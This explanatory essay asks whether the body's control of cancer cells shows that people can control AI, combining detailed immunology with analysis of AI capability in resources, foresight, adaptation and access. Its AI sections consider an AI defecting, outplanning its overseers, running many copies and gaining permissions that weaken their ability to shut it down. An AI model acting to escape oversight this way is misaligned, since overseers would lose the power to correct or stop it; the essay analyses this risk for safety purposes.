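# Capability asymmetry: a cancer cell against its body, an AI against its overseers

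## What is being compared, and what does "capability" mean for a cell or an AI?

Capability asymmetry is a large difference in what two parties can do. It matters most when one party is supposed to control the other, as a body controls its cells or people try to control an artificial intelligence (AI). An AI's overseers are the people, institutions and AI systems that check, correct or stop it. Some writers on AI safety compare a misbehaving AI to a cancer cell, and a few find the comparison reassuring because most people live for decades without a cancer, even though a human body holds trillions of cells that could in principle become cancerous. The obvious objection is that a cancer cell is far weaker than the body around it, while an AI may equal or surpass its overseers.

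### What a cancer is

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes five kinds of cooperation among a body's cells. Cells limit their own division, die when signalled to, split up the body's work, share resources and maintain their common surroundings. In a cancer this cooperation breaks down. The paper calls the breakdown cheating, which it defines as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheater a fitness advantage (more success at leaving descendants). Aktipis and colleagues do not mean that the cell has a motive or follows a strategy, since the "rules" include behaviour that genes encode.

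Doctors call a mass of useless, overgrowing cells a cancer once it invades, either by breaking through the membrane that bounds its tissue or by seeding growths elsewhere in the body.

The cancer cells in the mass form a clone, meaning they all descend from one ancestor cell. If a mutation makes a cell divide faster or survive longer, its descendants inherit the change and multiply, and some of them pick up further changes. This is somatic evolution, natural selection among the cells of a single body during its lifetime. According to *Applying ecological and evolutionary theory to cancer*, biologists have described cancer in these terms since the mid-1970s. Selection also acts among whole organisms. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, a 2025 essay, explains that this selection has produced many mechanisms of tumour suppression, while selection among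 cells favours proliferation, survival and cancer. Neither process is likely to eliminate the other. *Physical foundations of biological complexity* (2018) argues that cheater cells are probably inevitable in any group of cells, for the same reasons that parasites arise in any system of things that copy themselves.

A cancer is a cell lineage that escapes the controls by which a multicellular body makes its cells cooperate. Some biologists go further, and *Integrating genetic and nongenetic drivers of somatic evolution during carcinogenesis* (2020) treats the start of a cancer as the birth of a new species. On this view, the host tissue determines where a normal cell sits, what it does and when it dies, so the cell's fitness is the same as the host's, whereas a cancer evolves independently. Whether or not a cancer counts as a species, the lineage matters because "a cancer cell against its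 body" can mean one cell over a few hours or a clone of billions over many years, and the odds in those two contests are very different. Similarly, the AI in the comparison might be one running copy of a model, all the copies running at once, or a series of models in which each replaces the last.

### The inference from bodies to AI

Spelled out, the reassuring argument has four lines.

1. Bodies control vast numbers of potential defectors, namely their own cells.
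2. AI systems are potential defectors from the society that builds and uses them.
3. The kinds of control that work on cells would also work on AI systems.
4. So people can keep AI systems under control too.

Line 3 usually goes unstated, and it is the step that the capability objection challenges. Someone can accept that bodies police their cells well and that an AI might defect, yet still reject the conclusion, because the body's methods may work only on opponents as weak as a cell. A defender of line 3 could respond by showing either that AI systems are also much weaker than their overseers or that at least some of the body's methods do not depend on having a weaker opponent.

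*superintelligence is cancer*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, makes its argument through a parable. In a mat of bacteria, long before the first animals, some cells predict a "super-cell" that drops every limit on size, energy use and lifespan and eats all the others. The post then points out that ordinary, limited cells instead banded together into bodies, which spread across the Earth. It also raises an objection about power, which compares a superintelligence with one human, and gives two answers. The first is that the fair comparison is with the whole of human civilisation, and the second is that a cancer cell is far more powerful than a normal cell.

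This last answer makes the wrong comparison. The body holds a cancer in check, and a cancer cell's advantage over neighbouring cells tells us little about its advantage over the body. The appeal to civilisation is more serious because it changes who counts as the controller, and its worth depends on whether many weaker overseers can combine their strength. In any case, the post does not go as far as line 4. It predicts that people "would surely fail to control" a superintelligence, and recommends better cooperation among humans as an alternative to building one.

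Other writers draw weaker conclusions from the analogy. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) takes a few design principles from the immune system, such as defence at many points at once and safeguards against attacking healthy tissue, and suggests only that they may help in designing ways to align AI with human intentions. Immune systems evolved through a long arms race with germs, the paper notes, but the overseers of AI have had no comparable practice.

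The same biology can also support a more pessimistic reading. A forum commenter, random developer, uses cancer as the model for how alignment fails. The commenter argues that every cell is under pressure to stop being "aligned" with its body, and that if AI models begin to learn continuously after release, natural selection will act on them too and their alignment will tend to decay from one model to the next. This worry is separate from the capability objection, because it would apply to weak AI systems as much as to strong ones. But it does show that line 1 can support either reading, since bodies control their cells but defectors keep appearing.

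### Four parts of capability

To call one party "stronger" than another runs together several things that can come apart. Four of them are worth measuring separately.

Resources are what a party can use in the contest. A cell's resources are nutrients, energy, space and the number of its descendants, while an AI's are computing power, money and the number of copies running at once.

Foresight is how far ahead a party can steer towards a goal, and over how wide a range of events. A chess program that searches twenty moves ahead has more foresight in chess than a player who sees five.

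Speed of adaptation is how quickly one side changes its behaviour after the other side changes. A cancer clone adapts by mutation and selection over rounds of cell division. Some of the body's defences adapt much more slowly because they change only over generations of animals. Athena Aktipis gives the example of elephants in *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* (Scientific American, 2021). Elephants have 40 copies of their version of TP53, a gene that suppresses cancer, while humans have two, and the elephant lineage gained copies as it evolved larger bodies. An AI can adapt within a single task by trying another route when one fails, or between versions when its developers retrain it. Its overseers adapt by writing new rules and building new monitors.

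Access means who can inspect, alter or stop whom. A body has a great deal of access to its cells. Aktipis describes a normal cell as able to divide only with "permission", in the form of growth signals that its neighbours set off. Inside the cell, TP53 collects signs of trouble, such as a rising number of mutations or malformed proteins. Its protein can halt cell division and start DNA repair, and can trigger the cell's death if repair is not enough. Immune cells patrol from outside. The body can therefore inspect and stop a cell from within, which no human institution can do with its members. But a mutation can break this internal control because it sits inside the cell it is meant to stop. Aktipis cites work by Anna Trigos and her colleagues on tumours from more than 9,000 patients, in which the genes that help to regulate cooperation between cells were often damaged.

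AI developers start with most of the access. They hold the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, and can copy, test, retrain or delete them. An AI that can run programs on its developers' computers may gain some access of its own.

An advantage in one part of capability can make up for a deficit in another. A child can unplug a chess computer that would beat her in every game. So evidence that an AI is cleverer than its overseers does not by itself settle whether they can control it, though it does raise the question of how long they will be able to shut it down.

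### Foresight and the cognitive light cone

Foresight is the hardest of the four to compare between a cell and a machine, and the biologist Michael Levin has proposed a common measure for it, the cognitive light cone. It is smaller than the future light cone of physics, which is the region of space and time that an event can affect. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026), a preprint posted in April that has not been peer reviewed, defines the cognitive light cone as the size of the largest goal an agent can actively pursue, in space, time or any other dimension that suits the case. A goal here is a state towards which a system corrects itself, so even a thermostat has one. The reach of an agent's senses does not count. In the paper's example, being able to see and feel a tumour does not enable anyone to cure it.

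A single cell regulates things like the acidity around it and its own food supply, so its cone is tiny. Tissue as a whole can correct towards a target that no single cell could pursue. If someone amputates an axolotl's limb, for example, the remaining cells rebuild the right structure and then stop. On this account, electrical signals make such repair possible. Channels called gap junctions connect neighbouring cells, and the connected network stores the target pattern as a pattern of voltages.

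In this theory, cancer begins when a cancer-causing gene or persistent stress disconnects a cell from the network. The cell loses contact with the large target and reverts to the goals of single-celled life, which are to feed, move and multiply. It treats the rest of the body as its environment, a place to take food from and dump waste in. On this view, cancer cells are no more selfish than normal ones and "just have smaller selves", because a healthy cell also serves its own goals, which its connections have extended to cover the tissue. The cancer cell's goals have shrunk so far that its growth can kill both its host and itself.

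By this measure a cancer cell falls far short of its body in both space and time, but an AI may well exceed its overseers. Lyons and colleagues observe that the best chess engines already pursue their goal further into the tree of possible moves than any human can. They also warn that AI exposes people to new risks, such as plans by "superior intelligences" that go beyond what humanity can predict and regulate. In this framework, the cancer cell does harm because its goals are too small for the body it lives in, while an AI might do harm by making plans too large for its overseers to follow.

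The evidence for the AI half of the comparison is thin. The preprint draws a light cone for a hypothetical alien or artificial intelligence, wide in space but shorter in time than a human's. This shape is a guess, unsupported by any measurement. The chess engine outplans people in chess but has no goals about anything else, so an agent can evidently have a deep light cone in one domain and none in another.

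That unevenness matters for the analogy because a machine, unlike a cell, can have both a narrow self and a long reach. *Norms at a Price* (2026) applies Levin's idea to large populations of AI agents and argues that, as the populations grow, the agents observe one another less, which loosens their ties to the collective much as a cancer cell's ties loosen. If that is right, such agents could have narrow goals like a cancer cell's without being as short-sighted.

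The theory of cancer behind the light cone is contested. The standard view is the somatic mutation theory, in which a cell and its descendants accumulate DNA damage until they grow out of control. *A bioelectric model of carcinogenesis* develops an electrical account of cancer, but it calls the mutation theory widely accepted and credits it with explaining inherited cancers and the late onset of most others. It also lists facts that fit the mutation theory poorly, such as that some chemicals, including chloroform, induce cancer without altering DNA, and that researchers have detected no mutations in some tumours. Sonnenschein and Soto (2020), in *Over a century of cancer research*, defend the rival tissue organization field theory, which attributes cancer to faulty relations between cells. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* finds that the electrical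 account fits this rival. The idea that cancer cells revert to ancient habits draws on another theory, the atavistic theory. *Stepping From Modeling Cancer Plasticity to the Philosophy of Cancer* objects that its proponents have not plausibly explained how cells became multicellular.

Which explanation of cancer is right makes little difference to the comparison of foresight. If mutation and selection drive cancer, a clone has no foresight, because selection only keeps what works now; if disconnection drives it, the cell has goals, but very small ones. The dispute matters more for Levin's proposals for aligning AI, where he assumes that restoring the connection is the cure.

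The two contests compare roughly as follows. The entries are a first sketch that still needs testing, above all in the right-hand column.

| Part of capability | Cancer cell against its body | AI against its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Far behind: one cell among trillions, though its clone can grow | Probably behind: overseers own the hardware, but an AI can run as many copies |
| Foresight | Far behind, or none at all | Ahead in some domains, such as chess; unknown over long periods |
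| Speed of adaptation | Slow for one cell; its clone evolves faster than the body's inherited defences | Possibly ahead, at least of human institutions |
| Access | Far behind: the body can inspect and kill it from within, unless mutation breaks the switch | Behind at the start; the gap may narrow as an AI gains permissions |

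## How badly is one cancer cell outmatched by its body?

A single cancer cell is vastly outnumbered by the other cells in its body. *Estimating T-cell repertoire diversity* uses a round figure of at least 10 trillion cells for the human body, and later counts are closer to 30 trillion. In *The total mass, number, and distribution of immune cells*, Sender, Weiss and colleagues (2023) combined tissue counts from many earlier studies with newer imaging data to estimate how many of these are immune cells. For a healthy 73 kg man, they estimate about 1.8 trillion (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.3 trillion), weighing about 1.2 kg in total. All the cells of a man of similar size weigh about 46 kg, according to *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*, so immune cells make up roughly one-fortieth of his cell mass.

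The ratio of 1.8 trillion to one overstates the odds against the cancer cell, though, because most of those immune cells are in the wrong place or of the wrong kind. Sender and colleagues found that nearly 80% are in the bone marrow and lymphatic system, and only about 2% are in the blood. T cells and natural killer cells are the main killers of abnormal body cells. A man has about 500 billion T cells, but only some of them kill. He has about 20 billion natural killer cells, which weigh 4 grams in total. Each T cell normally carries copies of just one receptor, a surface protein that fits a narrow range of molecular shapes, so nearly all T cells will pass a given cancer cell without reacting.

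How many T cells will react depends on the variety of their receptors. In *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on naive T cells, which have not yet met their target. They conclude that an adult has more than 100 million different receptors, with an average of about 1,000 naive cells for each, although some receptors are far more common than others. They also report older experiments that counted the T cells able to recognise one particular protein fragment and usually found between 0.1 and 500 per million. An adult has about 100 billion naive T cells, so between 10,000 and 50 million of them could recognise any one fragment. That is a fairer measure of what a cancer cell faces, but it may still be too high, since many of a cancer cell's fragments closely resemble normal ones.

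### From display to death

A T cell cannot detect what is inside another cell, so recognition depends on what the other cell shows on its surface. Cells constantly break down samples of their own proteins and carry the fragments to the surface on MHC class I molecules, a process called MHC class I display. If a mutation has changed one of the proteins, the cell may show a fragment that no healthy cell shows.

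Before a naive T cell can attack, dendritic cells pick up material from cancer cells and present fragments of it to naive T cells, as *Current state of cancer immunity cycle* describes. A T cell whose receptor matches a fragment becomes active and multiplies, which is called clonal expansion. Its descendants then travel through the tissues, touching one cell after another.

When one of these killer T cells touches a cell displaying the right fragment, it forms a tight contact and releases two kinds of protein. Perforin opens pores in the target's outer membrane, and granzyme B enters through them. Inside, granzyme B cuts the proteins that support the nuclear envelope and frees an enzyme that breaks the cell's DNA. If the damage is great enough, the cell dismantles itself.

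A cancer cell often survives a T cell's attack because it can repair itself. Calcium rushes in through the pores the T cell makes and triggers the cancer cell to patch its membrane. Weigelin, den Boer and colleagues (2021), in *Cytotoxic T cells are able to efficiently eliminate cancer cells*, measured the damage and repair in mouse melanoma (skin cancer) cells, using fluorescent markers for each type of damage. The calcium signal lasted a median of 30 seconds. Leaks in the nuclear envelope took a median of 49 minutes to close, and signs of DNA damage took about four hours to clear. Roughly three-quarters of both the leaks and the DNA damage resolved completely.

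### Why it takes several T cells

A tumour cell usually survives contact with a single killer T cell. Weigelin and colleagues filmed these contacts in a collagen gel, using melanoma cells engineered to display a fragment of a chicken egg protein and T cells that all recognised that fragment. More than 90% of individual contacts left the melanoma cell alive. In over 90% of the kills, two to nine different T cells had engaged the melanoma cell before it died.

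These numbers could mean that a few contacts are deadly and the rest useless, so that more contacts only raise the chance of a deadly one, or that each contact does some damage and the damage adds up. To tell which, the researchers checked whether earlier hits affected how soon a cell died after its last one. Cells that had already taken two or more hits died faster. The effect vanished when the researchers randomly shuffled the timings in a simulation, as expected if earlier hits mattered in the real data. They call this accumulation of damage additive cytotoxicity.

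The timing of the hits matters as much as their number. In the statistical model, the damage from one hit had an estimated half-life of about 57 minutes (95% confidence interval 33 to 112 minutes). If three equal hits land 50 minutes apart, the cell carries about 1.8 times the damage of a single hit when the third lands. If they land three hours apart, it carries only about 1.1 times as much, because it has repaired nearly all the earlier damage. Weigelin and colleagues concluded that killing a melanoma cell usually takes at least three hits with gaps of less than 50 minutes.

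The number of T cells around each tumour cell is therefore decisive. In live mice with melanoma in the skin, T cells gathered at the border of the tumour until there was about one for each tumour cell, but in the core there was less than one for every 250. Contacts between T cells and tumour cells lasted a median of 15 minutes, and over 95% did not kill the tumour cell. More than 86% of the tumour cell deaths followed contacts with several T cells. A body can therefore have an enormous advantage overall while its T cells are badly outnumbered in the middle of a tumour.

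These experiments probably overstate how well T cells kill cancer. The researchers had activated the T cells in advance and chosen them to fit the target, whereas many of those in a natural tumour may not recognise the cancer at all. On the other hand, melanoma cells are hard to kill. With cancerous B cells, which come from the immune system itself, a single contact tends to decide whether the cell dies, with no slow build-up of damage. Weigelin and colleagues suggest that the need for several hits may help the body by acting as a filter, since one misdirected T cell would rarely do enough harm to kill a healthy cell. This might explain why people can carry a few T cells that react to their own tissues without becoming ill, though the experiments did not test it.

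### Does immune surveillance prevent cancers?

Killing tumour cells in a dish does not prove that the immune system protects animals from cancer. Immune surveillance, the continual finding and killing of abnormal cells, was an unpopular idea for a time because researchers had found no difference in how often tumours arose in normal mice and in "nude" mice, which have no thymus (the organ where T cells mature). Researchers later learned that nude mice still have some working T cells. *Demonstration of an interferon γ-dependent tumor surveillance system in immunocompetent mice* (Kaplan, Shankaran and colleagues, 1998) helped revive the idea by showing that mice unable to respond to interferon gamma, an immune signalling protein, were worse at controlling tumours.

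Shankaran and colleagues (2001) ran the cleaner test in *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity*. They inactivated a gene called RAG2, without which mice have no working lymphocytes (the group of immune cells that includes T cells and B cells), and injected these mice and normal ones with a carcinogen. *FOUR KEY FINDINGS*, a summary from the team's university, Washington University in St. Louis, gives the results. Tumours developed in 58% of the mice without lymphocytes and in 19% of the normal mice. The team also let some mice age without the carcinogen. After 15 months, two of 11 normal mice had tumours, neither of them cancerous. All 12 of the mice without lymphocytes had tumours, and half of those were cancerous.

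Based on the carcinogen figures, lymphocytes prevented about two-thirds of the tumours that would otherwise have appeared. But 42% of the mice without lymphocytes stayed tumour-free even after a dose of carcinogen, so lymphocytes were not the only thing keeping damaged cells from forming tumours.

A further experiment showed that rejection depends heavily on how well a tumour displays its protein fragments. Some tumours that had grown in normal mice had low levels of TAP1, a protein that helps carry these fragments to the MHC molecules. When the team restored TAP1 and transplanted the tumours, healthy mice rejected them but mice without lymphocytes did not. The immune system was strong enough to destroy the original tumours but could not detect them well enough. Tumours that grow despite a working immune system are often hard to detect in this way.

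The nearest human equivalent is organ transplantation, because recipients take drugs that weaken the immune system to stop it from rejecting the new organ. Researchers divide the number of cancers that appear in recipients by the number expected in similar people from the general population. This standardised incidence ratio is 1 if there is no difference. *Cancer risks in recipients of renal transplants* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2017) pooled 11 studies covering 79,988 people with kidney transplants and found an overall ratio of 2.89. The ratio varied greatly by cancer site.

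| Cancer | Ratio to expected cases (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Pancreas | 1.53 |
| Lung | 1.68 |
| Colon | 1.85 |
| Stomach | 1.93 |
| Liver | 2.45 |
| Bladder | 3.52 |
| Thyroid | 5.04 |
| Kidney | 10.77 |

The overall effect is similar in other countries. *Mortality risk after cancer diagnosis in kidney transplant recipients* reports a ratio of 2.47 for England, and *De novo malignancy in organ transplant recipients in Taiwan* reports 3.33 after kidney transplants and 1.65 after heart transplants.

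Viruses account for much of the excess cancer among transplant recipients, so a ratio of about 3 does not mean that the immune system normally stops two out of three cancers. *Cancer risk following organ transplantation* (Adami, Gäbel and colleagues, 2003) notes a substantial excess of lymphomas, and the Epstein-Barr virus, which most people carry for life without trouble, drives many of the lymphomas that follow a transplant. In those cases, the drugs have weakened the body's control of a virus, which T cells can recognise as plainly foreign. Failing kidneys are also prone to cancer even before a transplant, which complicates the kidney figure. In the English data, breast and prostate cancers were less common among recipients than in the general population, perhaps partly because doctors screen patients before a transplant.

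These studies probably understate the immune system's role, because the drugs only partly suppress it. Even so, weakening T cells for years less than doubles the rates of lung and colon cancer. We would expect a larger increase if T cells were the main barrier to these cancers, so other barriers must do much to prevent them.

### Competition between clones

One of those barriers involves no immune cells. According to *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, normal cells in the oesophagus, or gullet, each gain about 40 mutations per year. Clones with an advantage cover less than 10% of the lining in people in their twenties, but can cover up to 80% in people over 60. Many of these clones carry mutations in genes associated with cancer, yet tumours of the oesophagus are rare.

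Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Precancer*, looked for an explanation in mice. They gave the mice drinking water containing a mutagen found in tobacco smoke, which produced a similar patchwork of mutant clones, and then imaged the whole lining of the oesophagus cell by cell. Ten days after treatment ended, each oesophagus contained hundreds of tiny tumours, some with only about 20 cells. Most disappeared over the following months. Earlier work had found an average of about one tumour per oesophagus a year after the same treatment.

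Competition from neighbouring cells seems to have eliminated the tiny tumours that disappeared. The immune system did not appear to be responsible, since the tumours contained no more immune cells than the tissue around them, and mice with severe immune defects lost their tumours at the same rate as normal mice. The tumour cells also weren't dying in unusual numbers or dividing too slowly. When the researchers switched on a gene that made some normal-looking cells highly competitive, the tumours disappeared faster as those clones spread. Fewer tumours disappeared when a drug removed the competitive difference between the clones and the tumours. The images suggested that expanding clones squeeze the tumours out of the lining and the tissue then sheds them.

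The winning cells were also mutants. Many had lost the function of Notch1, a gene that helps control when cells stop dividing and mature. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* describes how such clones come to dominate the normal human oesophagus, which still looks healthy, even though the same mutations are less common in cancers there. Competition can also hold back clones with more dangerous mutations. When researchers induced mutant p53 (the mouse version of TP53) in otherwise normal mouse oesophagus, the mutant clones took over most of the lining within a year. In mice whose lining was already full of other mutant clones, they reached only 5.5% of it, according to *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis*.

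The tumours that Colom and colleagues saw vanish were not yet cancers, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens in people, though the researchers did find similar small growths in healthy human tissue. The protection may also be temporary. Higa and DeGregori (2019), in *Decoy fitness peaks, tumor suppression, and aging*, propose that harmless mutants limit the malignant ones only until old age. But if the finding holds up in humans, a tiny tumour can be outmatched by neighbouring cells much like its own, which compete for space at least as well. These neighbours need not recognise the tumour as abnormal, and no central controller directs them. *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* cites an argument that many mutations in tumours serve mainly to hide a weakness that would otherwise make the tumour cells lose this competition.

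### How a slow body meets fast-changing cells

Inherited defences change only over generations, so if each new kind of abnormal cell required a new one, it would always evolve too late to help the body that needed it.

The law of requisite variety, formulated by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby in the 1950s, makes the difficulty precise. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control. Suppose a system can suffer *D* different disturbances, its controller has *R* different responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 100 disturbances and ten responses, at least ten outcomes remain possible. To hold the system to one good outcome, the controller needs 100 responses, one for each disturbance.

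For a T cell, the disturbances are abnormal protein fragments. A fragment on an MHC class I molecule is typically about nine amino acids long. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are 20⁹, or 512 billion, possible sequences of that length, about as many as there are T cells in the body. MHC molecules can hold only a fraction of these sequences, but that is still far too many for the genome to specify a receptor for each one.

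The body makes T cell receptors at random, before they are needed. As a T cell develops, it cuts and joins a few gene segments from a larger set and adds or deletes DNA letters at the joints. *How many TCR clonotypes does a body maintain?* estimates that this process could produce about 10¹⁵ different receptors, and notes that a set of T cells with one of each kind would weigh about 500 kg. Each person therefore carries only a small sample of the possible receptors. *Deep exploration of the TCR CDR3β repertoire* compared part of the receptor in T cells from 13 healthy donors and found very little overlap between any two donors.

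A sample of this size can be effective partly because one receptor can recognise several different fragments, as Sodi and colleagues point out. The body also needs hardly any variety to kill abnormal cells, although it needs enormous variety to tell them from normal ones, because perforin and granzyme work in much the same way whichever fragment the receptor recognised. Ashby's assumption that each disturbance needs its own response therefore fails at the killing stage, to the body's benefit.

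This arrangement also lets the body respond quickly to new targets. When a new fragment appears, the body often already has a few matching T cells and only has to multiply them, which takes days. The inherited machinery that generates receptors changes slowly, but it does not need to change each time the target does.

Fruit of Preterition's *The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer*, a short 2026 blog post, argues that a slower optimiser can hold back a faster one if it has enough resources. An optimiser here is any process that pushes the world towards some result, such as natural selection or a market. The post calls the immune system an "anti-optimizer" because it holds another optimiser back. On the post's account, the genome specifies the immune system once, while microbes evolve far faster. The body makes up for this with greater resources, devoting whole organs to defence against single-celled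 microbes. Likewise, the immune system usually keeps ahead of malignant cells even though selection acts on them much more quickly.

The blogger admits to knowing little immunology, and one reader corrected the first step. B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies, mutate their antibody genes at a very high rate, and those whose antibodies bind better multiply more. Part of the body's defence therefore also evolves quickly, which weakens the argument as a case of slow beating fast. The correction matters less for cancer than for infections, because the killer T cells that attack tumours do not keep mutating their receptors in this way. Against a cancer, the body relies more on the variety of receptors it prepared in advance.

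The claim about cancer also overstates the immune system's role. The transplant figures and the mouse oesophagus suggest that many abnormal cells fail for reasons other than immune attack, so the low rate of cancer is weak evidence that the immune system out-adapts them.

Besides resources, the post's argument relies on the "comparative simplicity of the attackers", which is the hardest premise to apply to AI. A cancer clone can try many variants, but no cell in it can study how T cells work or plan a way around them. Nature has more complex attackers, such as parasitic worms, but they breed much more slowly than bacteria. An AI system that can plan and also run as many copies of itself may not face this tradeoff between complexity and speed.

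## Why do cancers still win if each cell is so weak?

About one person in five develops cancer, and about one man in nine and one woman in 13 die of it. These "lifetime" risks cover the years up to age 75 and assume that nothing else kills the person first, as Sung, Filho and colleagues explain in *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026). An announcement of the same title from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC, 2026) estimates 20.6 million new cases and 9.8 million deaths in 2024. The death figures understate how often the body's own defences fail, because treatment saves many patients whose bodies had not stopped the disease.

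These risks can arise even if each cancer cell is very weak. Five people have about 150 trillion cells between them at any one time, and one of the five will develop a cancer, which usually descends from a single cell. So a defence that fails for fewer than one cell in 150 trillion can still fail for one person in five.

The number of cells is only part of the answer. A cell that survives the body's first defences leaves descendants that differ slightly from it and from one another. The body then has to stop the whole lineage, including whichever cell is hardest to stop.

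### How many variants a small tumour tries

A rough calculation shows how much a lineage can try without any cell planning anything. Suppose a tumour cell is 15 micrometres wide. A ball one centimetre across has room for about 300 million such cells, but blood vessels, fluid and normal cells take up some of it, so 100 million cancer cells is a cautious estimate. Each division adds one cell, so growing a tumour of that size from one cell takes at least 100 million divisions.

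The true number of divisions is probably much higher because many new cells die. Tumour cells double in about one to two days, while tumour volume takes about 60 to 200 days to double, according to *Adriamycin-resistant cells are significantly less fit than adriamycin-sensitive cells in cervical cancer*. At two days for the cells and 100 days for the tumour, the cells go through 50 rounds of division each time the tumour doubles, and deaths cancel out nearly all the growth. The tumour would then need about 5 billion divisions, over roughly seven years, to reach one centimetre. Some cells may be dormant instead of dying, which would lower the total, so a fair range is 100 million to 5 billion.

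Suppose each division produces one new single-letter mutation in the cell's DNA. That is a round number for healthy cells, and many cancers mutate faster. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each can change into any of three others, which makes 9 billion possible changes. If all are equally likely, 5 billion divisions give the tumour about a 40% chance of having produced any particular one. Disabling a gene is much easier because many different changes will do it. If 1,000 changes would each disable one copy of a gene, such a change will have occurred about 550 times in the tumour, or about 11 times with only 100 million divisions.

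Most of these variants disappear, because most mutations do nothing useful for the cell and most of the cells die. But if a mutation makes a cell harder for T cells to recognise, that cell's descendants tend to outlast the rest.

The search is good at finding single changes but bad at finding combinations. Two particular changes are billions of times less likely to occur in the same cell division than either one alone. A lineage will usually acquire both only if the first spreads by itself, through luck or because it already helps. A planner could accept a setback now for a later gain, but selection works against a change that is harmful now, even if it would help later.

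A tumour of this size also has less of a disadvantage in numbers, because its 100 million cells outnumber the naive T cells that could recognise any given fragment of its proteins, at least until those T cells multiply.

More cells and more divisions don't always mean more cancer, however. Whales and elephants have lower cancer rates than their size and lifespan would suggest, a pattern Aktipis and colleagues discuss as Peto's paradox. Bodies can evolve better defences when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In humans they often don't, according to *Is adaptive therapy natural?* (Thomas, Donnadieu and colleagues, 2018), because natural selection mostly favours protection up to the end of the reproductive years, and stronger defences have drawbacks such as slower tissue repair. Cancer therefore succeeds partly because evolution has done little to protect old bodies.

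### Elimination, equilibrium and escape

The immune system helps determine which variants succeed. It kills the tumour cells it can recognise and leaves behind those it can't, which then make up more of the tumour. Biologists call this immunoediting and divide it into three phases. In elimination, immune cells destroy the abnormal cells outright. In equilibrium, they kill some of the cells and slow the growth of others, so the tumour neither disappears nor spreads. Escape begins when variants arise that immune cells cannot recognise or that suppress the attack, and the tumour starts to grow again.

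By the early 2000s, researchers had good evidence for elimination and escape, but they had inferred equilibrium mainly from patients whose cancers went dormant for years. Catherine Koebel and colleagues (2007) produced equilibrium in mice. They injected them with a low dose of a carcinogen, and a fifth developed fatal tumours, according to Winstead's *Immune System Fights Cancer to a Draw*. The survivors looked healthy, but about half had small nodules near the injection site that contained both tumour cells and immune cells.

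To test whether these nodules were just harmless scars, the researchers waited 200 days and then gave some of the mice antibodies that depleted their T cells and blocked interferon gamma, an immune signalling protein. *Different evasion strategies in multiple myeloma* reports that tumours soon appeared at the injection site in half of the treated mice. Lab Online's *Editing cancer with the immune system* reports similar results in mice that the team left for up to 400 days, a large part of a mouse's life.

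The antibodies might instead have allowed new tumours to form. To check, the team repeated the experiment in mice that already lacked working lymphocytes. If new tumours were still forming at that late stage, some should have appeared in these mice too. *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma* reports that the treatment made no difference in these mice. Cells from the stable nodules also formed tumours when the researchers transplanted them into mice with weak immune systems. So the immune system had been restraining cells that were already cancerous.

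A few tumours left equilibrium without the researchers intervening. Their cells had become harder for the immune system to recognise than cells still in equilibrium. These tumours therefore seem to have escaped because they were harder to recognise, while the immune system stayed as strong as before.

The clearest human parallel is a case Winstead describes, in which two people developed melanoma after each received a kidney from the same donor. Doctors had treated the donor for melanoma 16 years earlier and considered the donor cured. The donor's immune system had probably held a few remaining melanoma cells in check, and the drugs the recipients took to prevent rejection probably let those cells grow. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that equilibrium in humans can last for many years.

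Equilibrium may also depend on constant immune activity. *IFNγ is a central node of cancer immune equilibrium* describes later mouse experiments in which an engineered virus delivered an immune-stimulating protein to melanomas. After three doses the tumours shrank, but they grew back in every mouse once treatment stopped. With a dose every three days, most tumours stayed in equilibrium, though none disappeared completely and some kept growing throughout.

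### How lung tumours hide part of their display

A human tumour can become less visible to T cells by losing some of its MHC class I molecules (called HLA in humans), which display protein fragments to those cells. Each person has up to six kinds of class I molecule, three from each parent, and each kind can hold a different range of fragments. If a cancer cell loses the class I genes inherited from one parent, it can no longer display the fragments that only those molecules could hold.

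*Allele-Specific HLA Loss and Immune Escape in Lung Cancer Evolution* (McGranahan, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2017) cites a patient in whom this apparently happened during treatment. Doctors had given the patient T cells that recognised a common cancer mutation, but only when one particular HLA molecule displayed the mutated fragment. A tumour that resisted the treatment had lost the gene for that molecule.

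Nobody knew how common such losses were, because HLA genes vary so much between people that standard software discards much of the DNA data from that region. McGranahan and colleagues wrote a program that compares each tumour with the patient's own HLA genes instead of a standard human genome. They found that 36 of 90 early-stage lung cancers (40%) had lost one parent's copy of an HLA gene. The loss was more common in squamous cell carcinomas (61%) than in adenocarcinomas (29%). Only three patients had tumours with mutated HLA genes, so deletion seems to be more common than mutation.

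The timing of the losses suggests that they were a response to immune attack. The team had samples from several regions of most tumours. In 22 of the 34 tumours where they could tell whether all the cancer cells had the loss, only some did, so it must have happened after the tumour had begun to diversify. In a separate group of 37 patients whose lung cancer had spread to the brain, seven had the loss only in the brain tumour and one had it only in the lung. This also suggests that the loss happened late, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

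Lung cancers often lose pieces of chromosome at random, so some HLA losses must be accidents that did nothing for the tumour. The researchers simulated how many to expect by chance, based on how much DNA each tumour had lost elsewhere. Small deletions around the HLA genes were significantly more common than in the simulations, but losses of the whole chromosome arm were not. Selection therefore probably favoured many of the small deletions, but 40% overestimates the share of tumours that escaped this way. The figure may still underestimate how many tumours hide some of their display, because *MHC Hammer reveals genetic and non-genetic HLA disruption in cancer evolution* reports that cancers often turn down their HLA genes without deleting them.

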